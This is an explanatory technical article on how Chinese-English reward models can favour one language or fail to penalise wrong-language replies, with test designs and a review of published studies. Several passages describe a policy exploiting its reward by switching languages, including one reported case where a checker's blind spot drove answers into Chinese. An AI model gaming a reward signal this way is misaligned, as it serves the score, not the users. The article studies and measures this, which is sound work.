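# Language bias and language switching in Chinese-English chat reward models

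## How a Chinese-English chat reward model scores a reply

A reward model is trained to estimate, as a single number, how much people would like a given reply to a prompt. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a chat model, called the policy, writes replies, receives scores for them and learns to produce more replies like those that scored well. When users write in both Chinese and English, the reward model may favour one language over the other even when the content is the same. It may also fail to penalise a reply in a language the user did not ask for. The policy may then start to answer Chinese questions in English, or to mix the two languages.

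A user might type 感冒了要吃抗生素吗？ ("Should I take antibiotics for a cold?"). One reply is 一般不用。感冒多由病毒引起，抗生素对病毒无效。 The other is its English translation, "Usually not. Viruses cause most colds, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses." The medical content is the same, but the Chinese reply should score higher because the user wrote in Chinese and gave no sign of wanting English. How much higher is a judgment call, and a request to answer in English would reverse the order. A reward model has no built-in rule for this. It scores replies using what it learned from its training comparisons, and it may have learned nothing from them that applies to this pair.

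### From preference pairs to a score

In each comparison, a person reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better reply. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes its comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. Its test set for reward models holds 16,038 pairs from 6,120 people; 8,842 of the prompts are in English and 1,823 in Chinese. Companies also give annotators written criteria, as Zhipu AI did for the Chinese pipeline described in *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024).

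The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Training fits that number to the votes through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two strengths into the odds of one beating the other:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score. A lead of 0 means a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 means 0.73 and a lead of 3 means 0.95. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen reply leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1, and training raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other's. Because the formula uses only the lead, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. This property causes most of the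 problems with language.

An LLM judge does a similar job without this training. It is a general language model that a developer prompts with instructions, a question and one or two replies, and it either grades a reply (pointwise scoring) or chooses between two (pairwise scoring). *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of evaluator, giving the judges a written 1-to-5 rubric and the reward models only the conversation. A developer can change a judge's criteria by editing the prompt, but changing a reward model's criteria takes more training because they are in its weights. The wording of a judge's prompt can affect its accuracy considerably. When Frick and colleagues asked evaluators to pick the correct reply out of two, Claude 3.5 averaged 68% with one judging prompt and 59% with another, while the best trained reward model scored 69%. Reward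 models are much more practical when one prompt has dozens of replies, since they give each reply its own number. Frick and colleagues found that judges do not easily scale to comparing 32 replies at once.

### What the policy does with the score

During RLHF, the policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each reply on its own, although it was trained on pairs of replies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a typical recent setup. A 72-billion-parameter reward model scores the final answer and ignores the reasoning before it. The developers add a separate penalty for language mixing, but only when the prompt is purely English, so the penalty doesn't cover an English answer to a Chinese question.

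Two common algorithms turn scores into updates. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a second network, the value function, to predict the score the policy can expect. The advantage is the actual result minus the prediction. PPO makes the words of that reply more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It stops updating a word once the word's probability has moved past a set ratio (20%, say) in the favoured direction.

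Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value network. DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-V3 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and each reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes four replies to the question about the cold, all with the same content: three in Chinese that score 2.0 and one in English that scores 2.5. The English reply gets an advantage of +1.73 and each Chinese reply gets −0.58. If the English reply had scored only 2.05, the advantages would have been the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. In real groups, the replies also differ in quality, and those differences outweigh a gap that small. But on easy questions, where the replies are about equally good, a slight preference for one language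 can decide which reply the policy moves towards.

Both methods usually include a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which subtracts β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) from the reward. Here π is the policy's probability of writing reply y to prompt x, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before RLHF, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty sharply lowers the reward for replies that the starting model would hardly ever have written. Lambert lists switching languages, along with repeated text and excessive special characters, among the signs that a policy has gone "off the rails" while optimizing for reward, and the KL penalty is the usual guard against this.

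How good a guard it is depends on β. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

If the English reply scores Δ higher than the Chinese one, its odds against the Chinese reply are therefore multiplied by e^(Δ/β). When Δ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, that factor is about 148. If the starting model wrote the English version once for every thousand Chinese ones, the ideal policy would write it about 148 times for every thousand. Actual training shifts the odds in the same direction, but by less.

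### Why training can leave the language preference open

It helps to split the score of a reply into three parts:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(language of y) + m(x, y)

The first term, q, is the quality of the content. The language term, b, is what the reward model adds or subtracts because the reply is in Chinese or English. The mismatch term, m, is zero when the reply is in the language the request calls for and should be negative otherwise. Zhou and colleagues similarly split scores into content, the evaluator's uncertainty about the text, and a fixed amount per language. They didn't need a mismatch term because they translated each prompt and reply together, so the reply was always in the same language as its prompt.

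A plain sum is a simplification. In their data, 18.8% of the variance in centred scores came from particular items scoring higher or lower in particular languages, which a fixed amount per language can't capture. The sum is still good enough to show what the loss does and does not determine.

Suppose every training pair consists of two Chinese replies to a Chinese prompt or two English replies to an English prompt. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Both replies in a pair have the same language term b, so it cancels, and both match the prompt's language, so the mismatch term m is zero. The difference is therefore q(chosen) − q(rejected). The table below shows this calculation for three reward models that differ only in their English language term. All three have a Chinese language term of 0 and no mismatch penalty.

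| | b(English) = −3 | b(English) = 0 | b(English) = +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English training pair, better reply (q = 2) | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| English training pair, worse reply (q = 1) | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Loss on that pair | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Question about the cold, Chinese reply (q = 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Question about the cold, English translation (q = 2) | −1 | 2 | 5 |

All three fit the training data equally well, but one scores the English translation far below the Chinese reply, one scores the two equally, and one scores the translation far above. Testing on held-out pairs of the same kind cannot distinguish them either. This is how Zhou and colleagues could find large score differences between languages in evaluators with pairwise accuracy above 90%. The mismatch term is equally unconstrained, since no pair of this kind compares a reply in the right language with one in the wrong language.

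The comparisons give no reason to expect b to be near zero, but they don't imply that it is random or large either. The network starts from a pretrained language model and shares its weights across both languages, which influences b and may leave it near zero.

When a training pair has one reply in each language, the loss depends on the replies' languages. If the prompt is Chinese and the replies have identical content, the English score minus the Chinese score is b(English) − b(Chinese) + m. If annotators pick the Chinese version 19 times out of 20, the loss is lowest when the English version scores 2.94 lower. The loss still does not determine b and m separately, but the sum is enough to steer the policy on Chinese prompts.

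Such pairs can also train a model to do the wrong thing. *CroCo* (2026) trained chat models directly on preference pairs whose two replies were in different languages, without a separate reward model. When the prompt was in the language of the rejected reply, so that the preferred reply was always in a different language from the prompt, performance dropped in six of seven languages, by up to 4.7 points in French.

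### Faults in the score and behaviour in the policy

A score gap between languages and a missing penalty for wrong-language replies are separate faults, and a reward model can have either one alone. Suppose a reward model scores English 1 point higher than Chinese but deducts 3 points for a reply in the wrong language. The English answer to the question about the cold then scores 2 points below the Chinese one, so the reward doesn't favor switching. If the model instead scores both languages equally and deducts nothing for a mismatch, the Chinese answer and its English translation get the same score. Nothing pushes the policy into English, but only the KL penalty keeps it in Chinese. If the policy writes better medical answers in English, the difference in quality alone will make it switch.

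For the policy, too, answering in English and mixing languages are separate behaviors. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) reports whole-answer switching in the opposite direction, in a policy that had English-only training data but came to write 64.4% of its answers in Chinese. The reward combined overlap with the correct answer and an automatic contradiction check that worked in English. According to the paper, Chinese text did about as well on overlap and was less likely to be penalized by the checker. By that account, a score gap drove the switch, although no chat reward model was involved.

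A policy can mix languages without such a gap. According to *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral AI's reasoning model, early training runs on maths and coding problems without language constraints often produced English, Chinese and Russian words in the same output. No chat reward model that favoured English caused this. Conversely, a reward model may have both faults while the policy still answers Chinese questions in Chinese, because the KL penalty is strong or because the policy produces English replies too rarely for training to reinforce them. The policy's replies are therefore weak evidence of whether the reward model is sound.

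### The whole-conversation gap and the reply-only gap

Two gaps measure a reward model's preference for English. The whole-conversation gap is the English score minus the Chinese score when both prompt and reply are translated. The reply-only gap is the same difference when the prompt stays Chinese and only the reply is translated. In the three-term sum, the whole-conversation gap is b(English) − b(Chinese), and the reply-only gap is b(English) − b(Chinese) + m.

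They can also differ because a reward model may add an amount that depends only on the prompt, which pairwise training does not determine either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that shifting both replies' scores by the same prompt-dependent constant leaves the comparison probability unchanged. Translating the prompt can change this constant, and with it the whole-conversation gap. The change gives the policy no reason to prefer one reply over another, because the policy chooses the reply but not the prompt. GRPO explicitly removes the constant by subtracting the average score of the group of replies to the same prompt.

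Suppose the Chinese question with the Chinese answer scores 2.0, the same question with the English answer scores 2.5, and the fully English conversation scores 1.2. The whole-conversation gap is −0.8, which looks like a bias against English. The reply-only gap is +0.5, and a policy facing Chinese users gains half a point by answering them in English. (That is the gain from language alone, with content held fixed. If the policy's own English answers are better or worse than its Chinese ones, that comes on top.)

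Zhou and colleagues suggest that score differences like the ones they measured could let a model raise its reward just by switching languages. The worry is reasonable, but they translated whole conversations, prompts included, and the example above shows that a gap measured this way can even wrongly predict which language the policy will favor. Testing whether switching raises the reward requires scoring the English reply with the Chinese prompt.

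## Deciding which replies are in the wrong language and testing whether they lose score

Before a team can test whether its reward model penalises wrong-language replies, it needs a written rule for which replies those are. *Magistral* states the usual principle, that the model should reason in the same language as the user. That settles most chats, but it doesn't cover a Chinese request for an English email. A more complete rule finds the required language by going down this list and stopping at the first line that applies:

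1. the language that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) fixes for all replies
2. the language that the user has asked for, in whatever part of the reply the request covers
3. the language of the user's latest request, ignoring any text pasted in for the model to work on
4. if the latest message has no clear language (a link, "OK"), the language of the user's earlier messages

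A reply is in the wrong language if its main language is not the expected one. Names, code, quotations and terms that Chinese speakers normally leave in English don't count towards the main language. Stray English in a mainly Chinese reply is a smaller fault and needs its own label. Zhipu AI also gave its ChatGLM annotators an instruction on mixing languages.

Annotators should judge language separately from quality. Human reviewers did this in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), which varied the language of the question and the language requested for the answer. Only 61.4% of the replies they checked were in the requested language, so assuming that every reply complied would have mislabelled more than a third of them.

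The rule must also specify one required language for each request. *FEVO* (2025), which trains a financial model, deducts 0.5 from the reward unless the share of either Chinese or English in the reply reaches a threshold. This penalizes heavy mixing but not a fully English answer to a Chinese question.

### Hard cases

Suppose a user asks “I have went”错在哪里？ ("What is wrong with 'I have went'?"). English is only the subject of the question, so the explanation should be in Chinese, with example sentences in English. A good reply may contain more English words than Chinese ones, so annotators should judge its language by the explanation rather than by word count.

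For 把这封邮件翻译成英文 ("Translate this email into English"), the translation should be in English and any notes on it in Chinese. If the user pastes an English article and types 总结一下 ("Summarise this"), the summary should be in Chinese, since the article is only material to work on. Test sets need many requests like the translation one, where the task itself names the language. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that the model Command R replied in the requested language 69% of the time when the language request was part of the task ("Write an essay in Korean"), and about 85% of the time when it was a separate instruction.

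When a Chinese user asks for a Python function, the explanation around the code should be in Chinese, but English comments inside the code are fine because programmers often write comments in English whatever language they speak. English comments are wrong if the user asks for Chinese ones or if the existing code already has Chinese comments. The rules are stricter for calls to outside software. Field names stay in English because the software requires them, but a search term should be in the user's language unless the software accepts only English. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) calls a value in the wrong language an "Argument Language Mismatch" and scores it separately from a call with a broken structure.

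Product names and terms such as iPhone and API can stay in English, because Chinese speakers write them that way and a translation may be harder to understand. But if the user wrote only in Chinese, "performance" is stray English in 这个方案的performance很好 ("This plan's performance is good"), because Chinese has an ordinary word for it, 性能. Annotators will disagree about words like "bug" and "offer", so the team should keep a list of accepted terms.

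Some prompts mix Chinese and English, such as 帮我review一下这个PR ("Review this PR for me", where a PR is a proposed code change). The grammar is Chinese, so the reply should be mainly in Chinese, though it may reuse "review" and "PR". An all-English reply is in the wrong language. If a prompt has a full sentence in each language and neither dominates, either language is acceptable, so the prompt doesn't belong in a test.

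If a user writes in Chinese for several turns and then types "Can you explain the second point?", the reply should be in English, because the latest request is the best evidence of what the user wants. The reply should stay in Chinese if the only English is a pasted error message, or if the user earlier wrote 请一直用中文回答 ("Please always answer in Chinese").

The system prompt can reverse which reply is in the wrong language. In an app for practising English, it may require English replies throughout, which makes a Chinese answer to a Chinese question the wrong-language reply. A system prompt that is written in English but doesn't specify a reply language doesn't change which language is correct. The reward model can only get these cases right if its input includes the system prompt.

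Some bilingual users clearly want mixing, such as a learner who asks for 中英对照 (Chinese and English side by side). There is little evidence about what other users want. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reports that native speakers found model-written mixed text more natural when the non-English language supplied the grammar than when English did. That fits the verdict on 帮我review一下这个PR. But the raters were not reading answers to their own questions, so the finding can't show whether someone who wrote only in Chinese would mind a few English words. Until a team has asked its own users, it is safer for replies to mix languages no more than the user did, except for accepted terms.

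### Measuring wrong-language output automatically

People can't label every reply, so researchers use automatic measures. The Language Confusion Benchmark of Marchisio and colleagues covers 15 languages and reports two main rates. The line-level pass rate is the share of replies in which every line is in the right language. To calculate it, the researchers split each reply at its line breaks and run fastText, a language identifier, on every line of more than four words. The word-level pass rate covers only the replies that passed the line check. For Chinese, it is the share of these replies that contain no words from an English dictionary. The researchers leave out the dictionary's capitalised entries so that names and acronyms don't count as errors.

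The line-level pass rates for Chinese, in percent, varied enormously between models:

| Model | Chinese prompt | English prompt asking for a Chinese reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Mistral Large | 66.0 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 69.9 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 98.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.0 | 91.3 |

These are all 2024 models. The jump from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 shows that a developer can fix the simple case quickly. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found the same jump in the 8-billion-parameter versions.

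The word-level rate is misleading on its own. Llama 2 70B averaged 97.9% on it across languages with non-Latin scripts, although only 10.5% of its replies to Chinese prompts passed the line check. The word-level rate excludes its English replies. Marchisio and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is low if either is low.

*Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) later added a measure based on entropy. *TLPO* (2026) kept the name "Word Pass Rate" but computes it as the share of all words written entirely in the target language's characters. Its "Response Pass Rate" is the share of replies in which every word passes. If the Chinese character set excludes Latin letters, a 200-word Chinese reply that contains "API" once scores 99.5% on the *TLPO* word measure and fails the response measure, but passes both of Marchisio's checks. Word pass rates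 from *TLPO* and Marchisio's paper are therefore not comparable.

The hard cases still need human labels. Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts that called for code, lists or one-word answers, because language identifiers do badly on such text. They tested single messages in a single language and cut replies off at 100 tokens. Their benchmark can screen ordinary questions and answers, but it gives no guidance on mixed-language prompts or language switches in mid-conversation.

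### Testing the reward model with a fixed Chinese prompt

These benchmarks measure what a policy writes. A test of the reward model starts from Chinese prompts for which the rule clearly requires a Chinese reply, and the reward model scores four replies to each:

- a good Chinese reply
- a faithful English translation of it
- the same Chinese reply with a few ordinary words changed to English
- a weak Chinese reply, with an error or an important omission

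The translation should keep the original's formatting and level of detail, and a bilingual reader should check it. Writing half of the originals in English and translating them into Chinese keeps awkward translation from always counting against the same language. A useful control for the version with stray English replaces the same words with Chinese synonyms instead. If the score drops just as far, the changed wording is causing the drop, not the English.

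The miss rate is the share of prompts on which the English translation scores at least as high as the good Chinese reply. Ties count as misses because an equal score gives the policy no incentive to stay in Chinese. A reward model that applied the rule perfectly would have a miss rate of zero. One whose scores didn't depend on language would have a miss rate of about 50%, because small differences in wording would decide each pair. The same calculation for the version with stray English gives a separate miss rate for mixing.

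The trade rate is the share of prompts on which the good English reply beats the weak Chinese one. It shows whether a policy that writes better answers in English could gain by switching, even if the reward model deducts something for the wrong language. Unlike a miss, a trade isn't always a mistake. If the weak Chinese reply tells someone with a cold to take antibiotics, a correct English reply may well serve the user better. If the Chinese reply merely leaves out why antibiotics don't work, it should win. The team should decide which outcome it wants for each kind of weakness before looking at any scores, and report the trade rate separately for each kind.

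The scores in this example are invented:

| Chinese question about | Good Chinese | English translation | Stray English | Weak Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| antibiotics for a cold | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| getting a rent deposit back | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| cooking rice | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| refunding a train ticket | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| helping a child with fractions | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

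The translation wins on antibiotics and ties on fractions, so the miss rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. The miss rate for stray English is also 40%, because of the rent and train questions. Good English beats weak Chinese on every prompt except rice, so the trade rate is 80%. The average reply-only gap is −0.26, so a team that looked only at the average would conclude that the reward model favours Chinese and miss the two prompts on which it doesn't. Five prompts are far too few for a real test. With 400, a measured miss rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

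A high miss rate can come from a preference for English or from the lack of a penalty for mismatch. Repeating the test with English prompts helps to tell these apart. The average English score minus the average Chinese score is then b(English) − b(Chinese) − m. The sign of m is reversed from the reply-only gap because the Chinese reply is now the one in the wrong language. If the result is −0.5 with Chinese prompts and +2.5 with English ones, the preference for English is half their sum, 1.0, and m is half their difference, −1.5, meaning a mismatch lowers the score by 1.5. This assumes that a mismatch lowers the score by the same amount in both directions, which may not be true.

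### Why pairs in a single language cannot reveal a miss

The language terms cancel in test pairs just as they do in training pairs. In the invented table, the good Chinese reply scores higher than the weak one on all five questions, so this reward model would score 100% on a benchmark made of those pairs, despite its miss rate of 40%.

M-RewardBench, a widely used test in 23 languages, doesn't compare replies in different languages because its makers translated each prompt and both replies together. *CroCo* reports 88.2% on it for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model whose preference data was all in English. That score is good evidence that the model can rank two replies in the same language, but it doesn't measure how the model scores an English reply to a Chinese prompt.

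### What published tests have found

The closest published test of reward models is in *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models and LLM judges. For one part of it, the researchers took prompts and good replies in seven languages, had GPT-4o insert words from other languages into a copy of each reply, and checked that the mixing was convincing. An evaluator's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the clean reply, so guessing would give 50%. Over 1,203 pairs, the five reward models scored between 71% and 88%, with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 at 84%. The judges ranged more widely, from 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 98% for the open judge Self-Taught Evaluator, and GPT-4o scored only 69%.

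That corresponds to the miss rate for stray English and shows that capable evaluators can overlook language mixing. But none of the seven languages is Chinese, and no reply was a complete translation. The evaluators are from 2024, so current ones may do better. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) still uses the benchmark, but it pools the results into one accuracy per language, which can hide a weakness on mixing.

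The evidence on replies entirely in the wrong language is about LLM judges. Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, describe a request to explain the economy in Hungarian. Their GPT-4o judge preferred a detailed English answer to a concise Hungarian one, so they rewrote the judging prompt to penalise the wrong language. They don't say how often this happened, and the judge seems to have put detail ahead of language rather than overlooked the language. *BYOL* (2026) includes a similar safeguard in its judging prompt, whose first criterion is that the answer must be primarily in the named language. Yeom and colleagues instead told their judge not to penalise language, because they wanted it to grade only facts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gave judges non-English questions, each with one answer in English and one in the question's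 language. Some judges, including Aya-Expanse-32B, almost always chose English, while others almost always chose the question's language.

There appears to be no published test of how often a reward model, given a Chinese prompt, scores the English translation of a Chinese reply above the reply itself. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes Chinese and examines whether scores stay consistent across prompting languages, but its main test is whether a reward model can pick the one culturally appropriate reply out of four.

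Existing votes could fill part of the gap. The 20 models in the Chatbot Arena data of Frick and colleagues include the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct, which often answered in English. If those two appear as often on Chinese prompts as on others, about 350 of the 1,823 pairs with Chinese prompts involve at least one of them, and many of those pairs probably set an English reply against a Chinese one. The replies would differ in quality as well as language, so the votes couldn't be used to calculate a miss rate. They could show how often people who write in Chinese choose a better answer in English, and that is the human figure to compare with a reward model's trade rate.

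## Measuring whether a reward model scores English and Chinese versions differently

Few published studies use the tests with a fixed Chinese prompt, but researchers have measured the whole-conversation gap, which is the difference in score between a fully Chinese conversation and its fully English translation. This gap is easier to measure because translated benchmarks already exist. It also matters whenever a team applies one cut-off score to both languages, for example to decide which replies to keep as training data.

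### From parallel conversations to two numbers

The measurement has four steps:

1. Collect conversations that have the same content in both languages, prepared and checked as for the fixed-prompt test.
2. Score both versions of every conversation with the same reward model and the same settings.
3. For each conversation, subtract the Chinese score from the English score, then average the differences.
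4. Pool the scores from both languages, pick one threshold, such as the median, and compare the share of English and Chinese conversations that score above it.

Using the same conversations in both languages makes the third step much more precise. A weak reply tends to score low in both languages, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared part. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the only noise left is the 18.8% of the variance that comes from particular items in particular languages. The margin of error is therefore about √0.188, or 43%, of what it would be with unrelated conversations in each language. Unrelated conversations would need to be roughly five times as numerous for the same precision.

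The fourth step is necessary because reward models have no common scale, so a gap of 1 point may be trivial for one model and large for another. The share of versions accepted in each language can be compared across models. Suppose the scores in each language follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the threshold lies midway between the two averages. If the averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart, 54% of the versions in one language and 46% in the other score above the threshold. If they are one standard deviation apart, the shares are 69% and 31%.

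### What happened across 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* is the main study of this kind. Zhou and colleagues took conversations from RewardBench, an English benchmark, and from M-RewardBench, which has the same items in 22 other languages. Both benchmarks have four parts: Chat, Chat-Hard (prompts designed to mislead an evaluator), Reasoning and Safety. The researchers used about 100 items per language from each part.

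Each benchmark item has a good reply and a worse one marked as rejected, and the researchers scored only the rejected replies. Good replies would have bunched near the top of the scale, leaving little room for a difference between languages. The results describe only how evaluators score weaker replies, and the gap between languages could be different for good ones.

Language had a statistically significant effect on the scores of all eight evaluators, which were four reward models and four LLM judges. The judges' average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, ranged from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi. The reward models scored Greek highest on average and English lowest.

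The reward models tended to give lower scores to languages with more web text. The researchers estimated the amount of web text in each language from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The Spearman rank correlation between web text and reward was −0.81, and the linear correlation was weaker, at −0.58. The link with web text was also weaker for the judges.

Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern on Safety and Chat-Hard, the only two parts where the researchers tried them. In all four tests, English was among the three lowest-scoring languages and Chinese was not, so both judges scored Chinese above English. The paper calls these frontier judges, but both date from 2025.

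This strong trend across 23 languages is weak evidence that evaluators are biased against English compared with Chinese. Both languages have a lot of web text, and they sit close together near the bottom of the reward models' ranking, with averages of −0.38 for Chinese and −0.54 for English on a standardised scale.

### Chinese against English for each evaluator

The tables below use the study's Chinese and English averages. Each cell gives the English score minus the Chinese score, followed by the English and Chinese scores in brackets. A positive difference means English scored higher.

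The four reward models, in standardised units:

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | +0.63 (0.58, −0.05) | +0.26 (0.18, −0.08) | −0.10 (−0.12, −0.02) | +0.63 (−2.47, −3.10) |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | +0.04 (0.71, 0.67) | −0.41 (−1.49, −1.08) | −0.41 (0.67, 1.08) | +0.24 (−1.10, −1.34) |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | −0.02 (0.75, 0.77) | −0.66 (0.13, 0.79) | +0.23 (0.83, 0.60) | −0.80 (−2.29, −1.49) |
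| Skywork-LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.30 (−0.21, 0.09) | −1.19 (−2.09, −0.90) | −0.14 (0.05, 0.19) | −0.54 (−2.72, −2.18) |

The four judges, in points on the 1-to-5 scale:

| Judge | Chat | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 14B | +0.22 (3.18, 2.96) | +0.35 (3.01, 2.66) | +0.06 (3.04, 2.98) | +0.35 (2.43, 2.08) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.15 (3.87, 4.02) | −0.42 (3.01, 3.43) | −0.15 (3.53, 3.68) | 0.00 (2.72, 2.72) |
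| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.20 (3.40, 3.60) | −0.26 (3.14, 3.40) | −0.08 (3.08, 3.16) | −0.14 (2.26, 2.40) |
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.19 (4.42, 4.61) | −0.27 (4.16, 4.43) | −0.24 (3.83, 4.07) | −0.22 (2.94, 3.16) |

Which language scores higher depends on the evaluator. M-Prometheus scored English higher in all four parts, while Skywork-LLaMA, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse scored Chinese higher in all four. BTRM-Qwen scored English higher in every part except Reasoning. Across the 32 combinations of evaluator and part, Chinese scored higher in 21, English in 10, and one was a tie.

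The direction can also change with the kind of prompt. Skywork-Gemma scored English higher in Reasoning and Chinese much higher in Safety. Averaging over models hides the differences between them. In Chat, the four reward models favour English by only 0.09 on average, although BTRM-Qwen favours it by 0.63 and Skywork-LLaMA favours Chinese by 0.30. Developers therefore can't assume which language a reward model favours, and have to measure it on the kinds of prompt that the policy will see in training.

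The first table standardises the 92 averages the study published for each reward model (23 languages in four parts) to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One unit is therefore the typical spread among those averages, not a reward point or the spread among individual replies, which is much larger. The signs of the gaps are still meaningful, but Skywork-LLaMA's gap of −1.19 can't be used as Δ in the KL formula or compared in size with BTRM-Qwen's +0.63.

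With about 100 items, differences such as +0.04 and −0.02 could easily have had the opposite sign by chance. The researchers tested all 23 languages together and never tested Chinese against English alone.

Translation quality is another possible cause. All the items were originally in English, so the Chinese version is always the translation. Zhou and colleagues say professional human translators translated M-RewardBench, whereas Zhang and colleagues say it was machine-translated. If some of the Chinese is awkward, a lower score for it may be partly justified.

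Zhou and colleagues also translated the judge's instructions, so each conversation came with instructions in its own language. This complicates the comparison for the judges, because the language of the instructions can shift scores by itself. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) found this effect in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, which covered four judges and 27 languages. They kept the texts the same and translated the instructions, rubric and score definitions from English into the language of the text. This raised the average score from Gemma 3 by 0.83 points and lowered the one from Aya Expanse by 0.32.

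Gemma's rise is partly due to its unusually low scores with the basic English prompt. But the change for Aya Expanse, which was also one of Zhou's judges, is larger than any of its Chinese-English gaps in the table. Chinese was not among the 27 languages, so nobody can use that figure to correct the table. A team that measures its own judge should run it with the instructions in one fixed language, then again with translated instructions, and report both gaps. Reward models don't have this problem because they receive only the conversation.

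### Why high pairwise accuracy gives no warning

Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better reply higher, but the language terms cancel in same-language pairs. Two reward models from the study show what this means in practice. The accuracies are in percent:

| Reward model | Chat, English | Chat, Chinese | Safety, English | Safety, Chinese |
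|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | 98 | 90 | 92 | 85 |
| Skywork-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 99 | 91 | 93 | 85 |

BTRM-Qwen and Skywork-LLaMA are almost equally accurate, but in both Chat and Safety, BTRM-Qwen scored English higher and Skywork-LLaMA scored Chinese higher. All eight evaluators were less accurate in Chinese than in English in both parts, so they were worse at telling good Chinese replies from bad ones. That is also a problem for training, but it doesn't show which language scores higher overall.

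Zhou and colleagues used held-out data to set a common threshold at the median score for each evaluator and part, then calculated the share of replies in each language that scored above it. Averaged over the four reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest shares was 43 percentage points in Chat-Hard, 37 in Safety, 34 in Chat and 20 in Reasoning.

The paper gives accuracies only for Chat and Safety, so the 43 points can't be compared with an accuracy. But even among languages with accuracy above 95%, the gap reached 34 points.

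Skywork-LLaMA was 93% accurate on English Safety items and 87% accurate on Ukrainian ones. At the common threshold, it accepted 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, the average scores differ by about 1.2 standard deviations. For the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the model correctly scored the reply that challenges the premise above the reply that accepts it in both languages. But the worse reply scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

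The 43-point gap is between the extremes of 23 languages, so it is not an estimate for Chinese and English. Even a much smaller gap would matter to a team that generates replies in both languages and keeps those above a fixed score for further training. With Skywork-LLaMA, the team would probably keep too many Chinese replies, and with BTRM-Qwen too many English ones. Checking only the accuracy in each language would not reveal this problem.

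### How much uncertainty explains

Since language models usually do worse in languages with less text, it is surprising that evaluators score those languages higher. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an evaluator has a less precise standard for good text in an unfamiliar language and so scores it more generously. To test this, they measured how improbable each reply was to the language model underneath each reward model:

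NLL = −Σ log P(t_j | c, t_1, …, t_(j−1))

Here c is the prompt and t_1, t_2, ... are the tokens, the pieces into which the model splits the reply. A higher negative log-likelihood (NLL) means a more surprising text. Languages with a higher average NLL also had higher average rewards, with a rank correlation of +0.81 when the researchers pooled the four reward models. For individual models, the correlation was between +0.35 and +0.67, and it was not significant for URM-LLaMA.

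This measure is a sum over tokens, and models split text in unfamiliar languages into more tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 9,441 for Hebrew and 3,603 for English, but about 34 per token for both. The total therefore mostly reflects the number of tokens, and it can't separate a model's uncertainty from the length of the text in tokens.

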